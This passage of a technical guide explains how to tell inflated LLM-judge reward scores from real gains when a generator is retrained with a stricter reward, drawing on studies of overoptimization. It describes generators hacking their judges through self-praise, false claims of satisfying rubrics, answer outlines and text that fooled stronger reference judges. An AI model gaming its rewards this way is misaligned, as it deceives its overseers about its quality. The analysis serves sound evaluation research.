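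The team can also pick each arm's best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which comes closest to what it would release. Here is a constructed case with scores from a reference judge:

| Steps | Old reward: distance | Old reward: score | Stricter reward: distance | Stricter reward: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6.3 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 9 | 6.8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 16 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 25 | 5.9 | 6 | 6.6 |

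The generator trained on the stricter reward trails the old-reward generator by 0.6 after 200 steps but leads by 0.7 after 400. At a distance of 4, it leads by 0.2. When each generator is scored at its best checkpoint, the old-reward generator leads by 0.2. The old-reward generator improved quickly and then got worse, perhaps because it began to exploit its judge. The stricter-reward generator was still improving when training stopped.

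These verdicts measure different things, so the team should choose its comparison rule before training and publish the full curves. Comparing at equal steps suits a team with a fixed budget. Comparing the best checkpoints is more useful for deciding which generator to release, provided the team selects them with one set of prompts and compares them on another. Both arms also need the same number of checkpoints, since an arm with more candidates has more chances of a lucky score.

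Matching two generators on distance from the starting model doesn't make them fully comparable. They can still have changed in quite different ways, and longer outputs tend to add up to a larger distance. *REBEL* (2024) compares its training method with the standard algorithm PPO on summarization. Its method reached higher rewards but moved the model further from the starting point, and late in training the two methods were similar in both respects. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, reward didn't change smoothly with distance, which the paper attributes to noise in training. A comparison at a single distance can therefore reflect a lucky or unlucky run.

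### CogEvol's old and hardened rewards

*CogEvol* reports this kind of comparison at two model sizes. For the 4-billion-parameter generator, the team retrained from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule, and states that only the reward differed. The generator scored 54.5 on games with the hardened reward and 37.3 with the old one. This stage of training didn't cover slides, and the slide score fell from 76.8 to 75.1 with the hardened reward and to 72.8 with the old one.

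The controls are harder to verify for the 27-billion-parameter pair, with game scores of 57.6 and 18.8. *CogEvol* says that both generators used the same recipe and that the old-reward one came earlier. Their reported gains and losses are consistent with a common starting checkpoint, and all reinforcement learning stages share the same main settings. But for this pair, *CogEvol* doesn't state that the data were identical, whether the old reward used the earlier judge prompts, or how the team chose the two checkpoints. The hardening combined the browser test with the hard failure gate, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

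The difference on games is too large to be explained by the choice of test cases. With 60 games scored from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can hardly exceed 50, and even then the margin on the difference would be about ±18 points, well below the observed 38.8. *CogEvol* reports no repeated runs, so we can't estimate the variation between seeds, but the smaller generators also differed in the same direction, by 17 points. A real effect of the hardened reward on games is by far the most likely explanation.

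The scorer was the hardened reward itself, which favours the generator trained with it. This matters less than usual for games, because a game that never responds to its controls is broken by any standard, but a page could still respond to clicks without being a good game. The program also skips controls it can't operate, such as drag-and-drop, so a generator could in principle avoid the gate by relying on them.

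Games account for the whole overall lead of 63.7 to 59.6. On the other 440 pages, the old-reward generator averages 65.1 and the hardened one 64.5, with each type weighted by its number of cases.

*CogEvol* also reports hand tests of complete courses, before and after the change:

| | Earlier build (24 pages) | Hardened build (30 pages) | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers could not enter the page | 2 | 0 | p ≈ 0.19 |
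| Page unusable for any reason | 6 (25%) | 3 (10%) | p ≈ 0.16 |

Fisher's test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If two entry failures fell at random among 54 pages, both would land in the first 24 with probability

$$\frac{24 \times 23}{54 \times 53} \approx 0.19$$

The difference between 2 of 24 and 0 of 30 is weak evidence by itself, and so is the fall in unusable pages. Both are weaker still because the prompts differed between the rounds and pages from the same course may share faults. *CogEvol* calls the results directional. They agree with the much stronger result from the automated test but wouldn't establish the improvement without it.

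EE-Eval, an external benchmark of interactive explanations, provides the only scorer that wasn't used to train either 27-billion-parameter generator. It maps a page's states and the moves between them, then compares the map with one that experts have approved. On 127 computer science topics, the generator trained with the old reward scored 57.96 and the one trained with the hardened reward scored 57.50. The hardened generator produced more pages without browser errors, 123 against 116, but chance could explain this difference (p ≈ 0.11) as well as the difference in scores. The near-tie gives little support for a large loss of quality. The topics are closer to code playgrounds than to games, but EE-Eval doesn't test code playgrounds specifically, so a loss limited to them might not appear in these scores.

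The 4-billion-parameter pair would be more useful for studying the code gap, because *CogEvol* describes that pair's controls more fully. The hardened generator in that pair scored 54.3 on code, almost the same as the 54.7 it started from, but the paper doesn't give the other generator's code score. With that score, a few more seeds and more than 18 code cases, the team could find out whether the hardened reward holds back code scores.

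### Five judges with one rubric

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues gave all five training judges the same rubric, so the arms differed only in the model that applied it. They tested the resulting medical generators on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. On a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, they cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens. They later had GLM-5.3-Flash, which trained none of the generators, score most of the saved answers again:

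| Training judge | Short limit: score | Short limit: answers cut off | Full set: GPT-4o-mini | Full set: GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.266 | 4.2% | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 16.3% | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.208 | 97.0% | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 76.4% | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 42.9% | 0.339 | 0.308 |

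On the full set, the choice of training judge made a difference of up to 0.043, more than half of the largest gain from training (0.082).

GPT-4o-mini was both the evaluating judge and one of the training judges, and this affected the ranking. Under its scoring, the generator trained against GPT-4o-mini tied with the one trained against DeepSeek. When GLM scored them instead, the GPT-4o-mini generator's score fell by 0.031 and the DeepSeek generator's by only 0.007, putting the DeepSeek generator ahead by 0.024. Scores still varied by training judge under GLM, from 0.285 to 0.332 across the four generators it scored.

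The short limit probably explains why the GPT-OSS-120B generator scored below the untrained model, but being cut off doesn't always lower scores that much. DeepSeek's generator hit the limit on 76.4% of prompts and scored 0.317, which is 0.021 below its full-set score, while the GPT-OSS generator scored 0.114 below its own. Perhaps important advice came near the end of the GPT-OSS generator's responses. Scoring the same 1,000 prompts under both limits would measure the limit's effect more directly.

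The training runs also used a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the judges saw cut-off answers during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, an explicit length penalty reduced the share of cut-off answers from 42.9% to 0.2% and raised the score under the short limit from 0.296 to 0.314. Which limit is fairer depends on how the generator will be used. If a product cuts answers off at 1,000 tokens, its users get the quality that scored 0.208.

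The HealthBench intervals, about ±0.01 on the full set, come from resampling prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. The paper mentions repeated seeds only for its science test, and another of its experiments suggests that this variation may be large. Liu and colleagues trained several generators with a pair of judges and ignored outputs on which the two strongly disagreed. Under the short limit, the score was 0.314 when they ignored no outputs, 0.273 when they ignored 2%, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. It is hard to see why ignoring 2% would hurt and 5% would help. If these jumps are mostly noise between runs, the noise is about as large as the 0.043 spread between training judges.

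The science test, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so an evaluating judge's bias can't affect the scores. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the training judge, and the generators trained against DeepSeek scored lowest. When the team tested one generator per judge on all 198 questions with the answer options in ten orders, the range shrank to 36.1% to 38.4%, and DeepSeek's generator was no longer last. The ranking of the judges is therefore uncertain even with five seeds.

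The effect of the judge also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team trained the whole model, the generator scored 0.296 with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, 0.317 with DeepSeek and 0.330 with a pair of judges, all under the short limit. When the team trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), all three generators scored 0.295. A controlled comparison shows a reward's effect within one recipe, which may not carry over to another.

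### Stricter rewards for job-search queries

In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. A good query names a suitable role and leaves out personal details such as employers and dates. An early rubric didn't penalize copying, and the generator trained with it produced queries averaging 106 characters, up from about 14 before training.

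The team then wrote a stricter rubric that penalizes copied text. In another arm, it added a fixed rule: a query that repeats six consecutive words from the profile, or a date range, gets the lowest reward. The model, algorithm and grader stayed the same. Scores run from −1 to 1:

| Generator | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.282 | 0.595 |
| Early rubric | −0.815 | −0.646 |
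| Stricter rubric | 0.374 | 0.559 |
| Stricter rubric and copying rule | 0.548 | 0.706 |

The training judge here is Qwen3-8B with the stricter rubric. The independent judge, Llama-3.3-70B, trained none of the generators and applied a rubric with one extra criterion. Both put the early rubric's generator far behind, and no plausible variation between seeds would explain a gap of 1.2 on a two-point scale. (Both judges do penalize copying, so they measure quality by the newer standard.)

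With the stricter rubric alone, the generator scored 0.092 higher than the starting model on the training judge and 0.036 lower on the independent judge. The decline is close to the margin of sampling error, so it is safer to read it as no clear change. For the best generator, the gain was 2.4 times as large on the training judge as on the independent judge. Some of that difference may come from the extra criterion, because the two judges used different rubrics.

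Liu and colleagues credit the copying rule with a gain of 0.147. This is well outside their margin of ±0.03, but that margin comes from resampling profiles, and they report no repeated runs. Without the rule, the generator's queries averaged only 17 characters, which is too short for six words in most languages, so the rule could seldom have applied except to queries with dates. It may have mattered earlier in training, or a few queries may have been long copies despite the low average. Some of the gain could also be luck, which three seeds per arm would help to check. Two other training algorithms scored 0.688 and 0.702 without the rule, so its value may be specific to GRPO.

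### An expert rubric tested by search results

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained at Vanguard, an investment company, to rewrite questions for a search system. The generator could be checked without a judge, because the main measure was the share of 9,000 test questions for which the top three search results contained the answer. One reward depended only on the search results. Three others added a rubric based on expert ratings, with a weight of 15%, 30% or 45%.

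Training with the search-only reward gave 71.94%, almost the same as the 71.91% without rewriting. The three rewards that included the rubric gave 74.00%, 73.62% and 73.92%. Two judges not used in training also preferred the answers a fixed model wrote from the search results of the rubric-trained generators.

The paper reports a single run for each result, but the three runs with different rubric weights partly make up for that. Their rewards are similar and their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so a lead of about 1.9 points is unlikely to be luck. The argument is weaker if all three used the same seed, which the paper doesn't specify, and there is still only one search-only run to compare them with.

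The study's headline comparison, with a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, is less clean. That reward gave 67.96%, and only 6.5% of its groups contained different rewards, compared with about 44% for the rewards with the rubric. Bansal and colleagues say they changed only the reward, but their table of settings lists another difference. They replaced groups with identical rewards in the other arms but deliberately kept them in this one, so that the lack of a training signal would stay visible. The gap of about 6 points therefore reflects both the reward and the replacement.

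## Find out whether the old score was inflated

Retraining with only the reward changed can show that the stricter reward lowers scores, but not whether the higher scores of the generator trained with the old reward were partly inflated. To find out, a team needs the old generator's outputs, preferably from several checkpoints, and a reference judge that wasn't used in training.

### How training collects a judge's errors

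Suppose the quality and the error in a judge's score are independent and normally distributed. The generator writes eight outputs for a prompt and we pick the one with the highest score. On average, the share of its lead that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error within the group. If they are 1 point and 0.5 points, the winner scores about 1.59 points above the group's average, of which 1.27 is quality and 0.32 is error. GRPO doesn't pick a single winner, but an error in an output's favour raises its advantage in the same way.

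Random errors mostly cancel out because they affect different outputs each time, but systematic errors, such as overrating confident summaries, accumulate. Error also accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead as training continues. Once the eight outputs are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25, error accounts for 80% of the lead.

Under this simple model, quality gains slow down, but quality does not fall. For quality to fall, the exploit has to make the answer worse. For example, sentences that praise the answer may take up room that the answer needed.

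### The 2022 result

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with reward models, which are trained on preferences between outputs to score each output. Human ratings at every step would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the data for training smaller proxy models, and the team then optimized generators against the proxies. As a generator moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, but its gold score peaked and then fell. This pattern is called overoptimization.

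The researchers optimized the proxy score with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning moved the generator further (in KL divergence) before it overoptimized, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Larger generators gained less from the optimization and overoptimized about as much. At a given KL divergence, adding a penalty on that divergence raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so a team's use of such a penalty is weak evidence that its old score was sound.

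*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization in the 2022 experiments. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes the amount of preference data in its scaling law. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's results, which came from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

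In these experiments, the gold model defines quality, so a falling gold score is a real loss by definition. A team checking its own generator has only a better judge as its reference, so the same pair of curves is harder to interpret.

### Plot both judges over training

The basic test is to score the same held-out prompts at each saved checkpoint with the training judge and the reference judge. Here is how the old generator's training might have looked in the running example:

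| Step | Old judge | Reference judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

Before training, the old judge already scored outputs 1.0 point higher than the reference judge did, which we can put down to leniency. By the end of training, the gap was 2.5 points. If the reference judge is right, 1.5 points of the generator's 2.1-point gain are inflation and only 0.6 are improvement. If a team now replaced the old judge with one as strict as the reference, the score for the same outputs would drop from 8.2 to 5.7.

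Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, plotted such curves for generators trained on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, both scored the generator on benchmarks outside the training data. On the medical benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's score for the 8-billion-parameter generator climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the judges widened from 29 points to as much as 44. Switching judges at the end would therefore have lowered the score by about 44 points, roughly 15 of which had built up during training.

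Claude's scores declined after their peak in all six runs with the ordinary reward:

| Generator size | Medical: best score | Medical: mean, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: mean, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The best of some 30 noisy scores is a little inflated, so the medical declines of 3 to 5 points are less certain than they look. That inflation is too small to explain the science declines of 16 to 22 points.

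The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. When training left out about half the criteria, the 8-billion-parameter science generator satisfied 88.3% of the test criteria according to GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, down from 89.5% with the ordinary reward. According to Claude, the stronger judge, the share rose from 46.0% to 53.4%, a gain that a team with only the training judge would have missed.

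We don't know how much of that gain would reappear if training were repeated, since nearly every result comes from one run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical generator was trained twice with the same dropout recipe. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The paper's headline comparison for that generator uses the 26.2.

### What a constant bias cannot do

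*Rubric Dropout* argues that the diverging curves are a sign of hacking, not just of a biased judge. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises.

The argument is correct as far as it goes. Write $\Delta Q$ for the change in true quality between two checkpoints, and $\Delta b_T$ and $\Delta b_R$ for the changes in the training judge's and reference judge's biases. In the constructed table, the old judge's score rose by 0.8 between steps 200 and 400 and the reference judge's fell by 0.3:

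$$\Delta Q + \Delta b_T = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \Delta Q + \Delta b_R = -0.3$$

Subtracting gives $\Delta b_T - \Delta b_R = 1.1$. If both biases were constant, this would be zero, so at least one of them changed as the generator changed. As with the old and new judges, the equations don't show which one. The old judge's scores may have become inflated by 1.1 points, or quality may have risen by 0.8 while the reference judge was increasingly harsh on something that training had made more common, such as headings and long lists. The second possibility is differential severity, which *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges the constant-bias argument doesn't address.

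The argument also holds only if the curves move in opposite directions. Between steps 0 and 200, the gap grew from 1.0 to 1.4 while both scores rose. An old judge that spreads its scores about 1.4 times as widely as the new one would produce the same growth without any inflation.

The training judge is the first one to suspect, because training selects for its errors and has no access to the reference judge's. In *Rubric Dropout*, the two judges disagreed mostly in one direction at the last checkpoint. On 41.5% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude did not, while the reverse happened on 2.5%. This fits an exploited training judge, but it would also appear if Claude were just stricter. The outputs are stronger evidence. Late science outputs all ran into the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which few readers would consider an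 improvement. Where the outputs are less obviously bad, the team can have people rate a sample from the checkpoint the reference judge scored highest and another from the final checkpoint.

### Count the new credit that a panel rejects

A rubric allows a finer test, because the team can look at individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues ask what share of the credit a generator has just gained is undeserved. They call this the exploitation rate:

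$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. $U_k$ is 1 if all three models on the reference panel reject the criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

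The team trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All four runs used the same settings. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the generators' answers to 300 test prompts per subject. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend.

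These rates cover only recently gained credit, so they don't mean that 65% of the final medical score was inflation. They can also rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 criteria between each pair of checkpoints. If the generator also gains 60 deserved credits, the rate is 40%. If deserved gains then slow to 20, the rate rises to 67%, although the number of false credits hasn't changed. Part of the rise under the weak judge may therefore reflect a generator that had stopped improving. It would also help to count all currently credited criteria that the panel rejects, since that measures how much false credit the score contains.

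Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's accuracy on "pass" and "fail" verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. This modest gap on ordinary outputs went with a very large one after training. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, as high as the panel's members. So when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, we can't assume the panel is right, and some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's own mistakes. Requiring all three models to agree makes such mistakes less likely.

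A model sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by type of error. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the output met only some of them. For example, a judge may give credit for advice to call a doctor when the criterion also asks for a temperature threshold. In another 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the output only implied it or left it out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A team that suspects its old judge inflated scores could start by checking criteria with several parts by hand.

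An external benchmark gives some support. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the generator trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on 1,000 HealthBench prompts at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a quarter of what it had gained. The generator trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at about 0.316. The fall of 0.015 is small enough for noise to explain some of it, and the final difference of about 0.04 between the generators is firmer. Training ran only once per configuration, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators trained against the weak judge showed the same rise of about 25 points in the exploitation rate. (Even the strong judge's generators lost to their starting model when judges worked without a rubric, a problem with the rubric and not with the judge's accuracy.)

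### A check that needs no second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic based on the generator's own probabilities. They show the generator the rubric, have it write ten outputs per prompt, and then measure how likely it finds those same outputs with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an output $o$. The difference is normally negative, and it approaches zero when the generator has learned to write the same way whether or not the rubric is in its prompt.

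Across the four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Two curves that both rise and level off can easily correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is the better evidence. On medical questions, with the weak judge, the two peaks coincided for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter generators and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end in every run.

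This makes $\Delta$ an easy way to find the point where further training stopped helping, but it doesn't measure how many points of the old score are inflation. Stopping late also lowered the panel's reward only slightly in these three runs, with the final checkpoints scoring between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best ones.

### Remove the suspected feature and score again

If the team suspects a particular feature, it can take the feature out of the old outputs and score them again. Suppose the old generator in the running example often praises its own answers. The team deletes those sentences from all 400 outputs. As a control, it takes fresh copies and deletes the same amount of ordinary text:

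| Version of the old outputs | Old judge | Reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Self-praise deleted | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Same amount of ordinary text deleted | 7.9 | 5.4 |

Self-praise raised the old judge's score by 0.9 points and didn't change the reference judge's, while ordinary text raised both scores by 0.3. So the team has traced 0.9 of the 1.5 points of inflation to self-praise. Without the ordinary text as a control, the team couldn't have told whether the old judge was rewarding praise or just length.

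Length is often suspected of inflating scores, but it is harder to remove because cutting text usually cuts content. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, outputs grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. One option is to have a model condense each output while keeping every claim, and a person check a sample for lost content.

The same approach would work for the code-playground gap in *CogEvol*. The old reward scored attractive pages too highly, so the team could strip the decoration from the old-reward generator's 18 code pages, leave the controls and explanations alone, and rescore the pages with the hardened scorer. If the score fell from 59.1 to about 54 and the other generator's pages lost few points when stripped the same way, appearance would account for most of the gap. Whether those points count as inflation depends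 on how much appearance should matter in a code playground.

### Tell the judge to ignore the feature

A team can also keep the same outputs and change the judge's instructions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPD Before RL*, after comparing two ways to prepare a generator for reinforcement learning on science questions. In one, they fine-tuned the generator on answers from a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the generator wrote its own outputs and the teacher guided it token by token. Both generators then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

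After 600 steps, many of the fine-tuned generator's outputs contained false statements that they met the rubric. One was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics. It described the derivation as complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and it received full marks. The other generator's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 outputs from the fine-tuned generator. The team had Qwen3-32B regrade those, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. A second check then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or was only a request for an answer.

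| Stage | Mean score, all 4,096 outputs | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 | – |
| Graded again with the new instructions | 0.4224 | 0.4073 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 | 0.0184 |

About half the original score disappeared without any change to the outputs or the judge's model. The score of the generator prepared by distillation fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The same judge can give a badly inflated score with one training recipe and a nearly sound score with another. A team therefore can't assess inflation by testing the judge alone.

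However, the new instructions were stricter in general, not just about empty claims, and a judge that has to quote evidence may refuse some credit that an output deserved. The distilled generator is a poor control for this because the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its outputs and the rest kept their old scores. Its overall score fell by 0.005, which means the regraded outputs lost roughly 0.3 each, compared with 0.57 for the fine-tuned generator's flagged outputs. Grading a random sample of unflagged outputs with the new instructions would show how much of the drop comes from general strictness. In the paper's main results on held-out questions, generators prepared by fine-tuning scored 0.682 and 0.815 with a different judge that had similar warnings, so the fall to 0.404 may be specific to certain checkpoints or to this regrading.

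Keyword searches also miss exploits that nobody has thought of. In another run, the teacher was told to write a complete answer but not told to maximize its score. The generator learned to produce outlines, with lines telling the reader to discuss this or provide that. One outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, scored 30 out of 30. Regrading the flagged outputs lowered that run's mean from 0.677 to 0.362.

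Inflation of this size also weakens training. In 41.2% of the fine-tuned generator's groups, all eight outputs got full marks, so the rubric gave GRPO no signal in those groups.

### Biases added on purpose

Nobody knows the true size of a real judge's bias, so in June 2026 Wang and colleagues, whose equation splits a score into quality, bias and noise, added a bias of their own. Their generator, Qwen3-4B, received its ordinary judge score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a friendly blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Because the team recorded the bonus separately, they could subtract the inflation exactly.

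The team tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight cases, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. This hacking began between step 68 and step 478. Within each dataset, it began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good outputs early in training. Self-praise rarely appeared in those outputs, and generators took more than 450 steps to exploit it. A judge that shows no sign of hacking at step 200 can therefore still be exploited later in a 600-step run.

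An inflated score did not always mean a worse generator than before training:

| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

All three biases limited how much the generator improved, but only self-praise clearly left it worse than at the start. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a model as judge, two of the three biased generators scored about the same as the one trained without added bias. A general benchmark may therefore not reveal the problem, perhaps because its judge rewards some of the same features.

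A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is cruder than most real biases, and the "clean" judge has its own biases. These experiments show how inflation develops once a judge has a flaw that a generator can learn to exploit, but not how common such flaws are.

The team also tested whether a language-model agent could spot the hacking from the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores alone. The best agent compared early and late outputs, and placed the onset of hacking within about 20 steps on average over the six runs. Two simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six. Comparing early and late outputs is also a sensible way to find candidates for the removal test.

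### When the reference judge is fooled too

Every test that relies on a second model assumes that the tricks that inflate the first judge's scores don't also inflate the second model's. That assumption failed in one case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the March 2026 study in which generators scored well with their training judges while a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated them lower and lower. Those ratings fell when the training judges gave a score directly. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the generators' scores rose with both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B, which looks like real improvement on a plot of the two curves.

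The best-scoring generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to avoid the task and write text that misled the judge into approving the output. Changes to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions, including rules against this behaviour, didn't stop it. The same behaviour also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the study's training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose the generator's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the generator above several much stronger models.

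This is partly because the reasoning judges were trained on examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and probably picked up its blind spots. Reasoning judges trained without those examples produced the usual divergence. But GPT-4.1 had supplied no training examples to any of the judges. It comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B, so a panel drawn from several companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, should be harder to fool, though how much harder is unknown. Disagreement between two judges is good evidence that something is wrong with at least one of them, but they may also agree because they share an error.

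The one warning in the curves was that scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, as if the generators had found a trick. The team identified the trick by reading the Llama generator's outputs, and it appeared consistently in the 100 or so that they inspected.

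## Find out whether the stricter reward harmed the generator

Even if the old score was inflated, the new outputs may be worse. A generator can stop exploiting the old judge and lose real quality in the same training run. A stricter reward can give the generator too little signal to learn from, or penalize outputs that deserved credit. It can also reward only the qualities it explicitly checks for, or penalize failures so heavily that the generator stops producing ambitious outputs.

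### Groups with nothing to compare

Under GRPO, a prompt teaches nothing when all eight outputs get the same reward. If the reward is pass or fail and each output passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of eight equal rewards is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Pass rate | Groups with eight equal rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |

Suppose the old judge passed half of all outputs and the stricter one passes 5%. Almost every group used to carry a training signal, but now two thirds carry none, although generating and judging them still uses compute. The generator scores below an otherwise identical one trained with the old reward because it has learned less in the same number of steps, not because it has lost any ability.

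A stricter judge can also restore the training signal. If the old judge passed 95% of outputs, 66% of groups were uniform. A judge that passes 60% would cut that to 1.7%.

The average pass rate can be misleading because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the average is 50%, but 66% of groups are uniform. The team should therefore count the uniform groups in the training log separately for each type of prompt.

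One remedy is to discard uniform groups and generate more. At a pass rate of 5%, this takes about three groups for each useful one. Increasing the group size to 16 would lower the share of uniform groups from 66% to 44%. A finer scoring scale can also help. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings reduced the share of uniform groups in seven of eight settings, and the generators trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, generators trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed less often with the verdicts of stronger models. Many of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs, so this is only modest evidence that a less accurate judge can train a better generator if it separates more outputs.

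A weak training signal could explain the code-playground gap in *CogEvol*. The smaller generator's code score hardly changed under the hardened reward, which is what we would expect if it had learned little about code pages. Because that reward is graded, all eight pages in a group get the same score mainly when the hard failure gate sets them all to zero. Counting such groups among the code prompts would test this explanation.

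### Good outputs that the judge rejects

A stricter judge usually accepts fewer bad outputs and rejects more good ones. When the errors are random, their main effect is to weaken the signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, give the average difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect output as

$$d = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

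If a judge accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 30% of good ones, good outputs earn 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.1. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The generator still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

False rejections also make more groups uniform. If 20% of outputs deserve to pass and the judge randomly rejects half of those, the pass rate falls to 10% and the share of uniform groups rises from 17% to 43%.

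Errors that follow a pattern are different because the generator can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the team could plant errors in the reward and still measure true accuracy. With a correct reward, both models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

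| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
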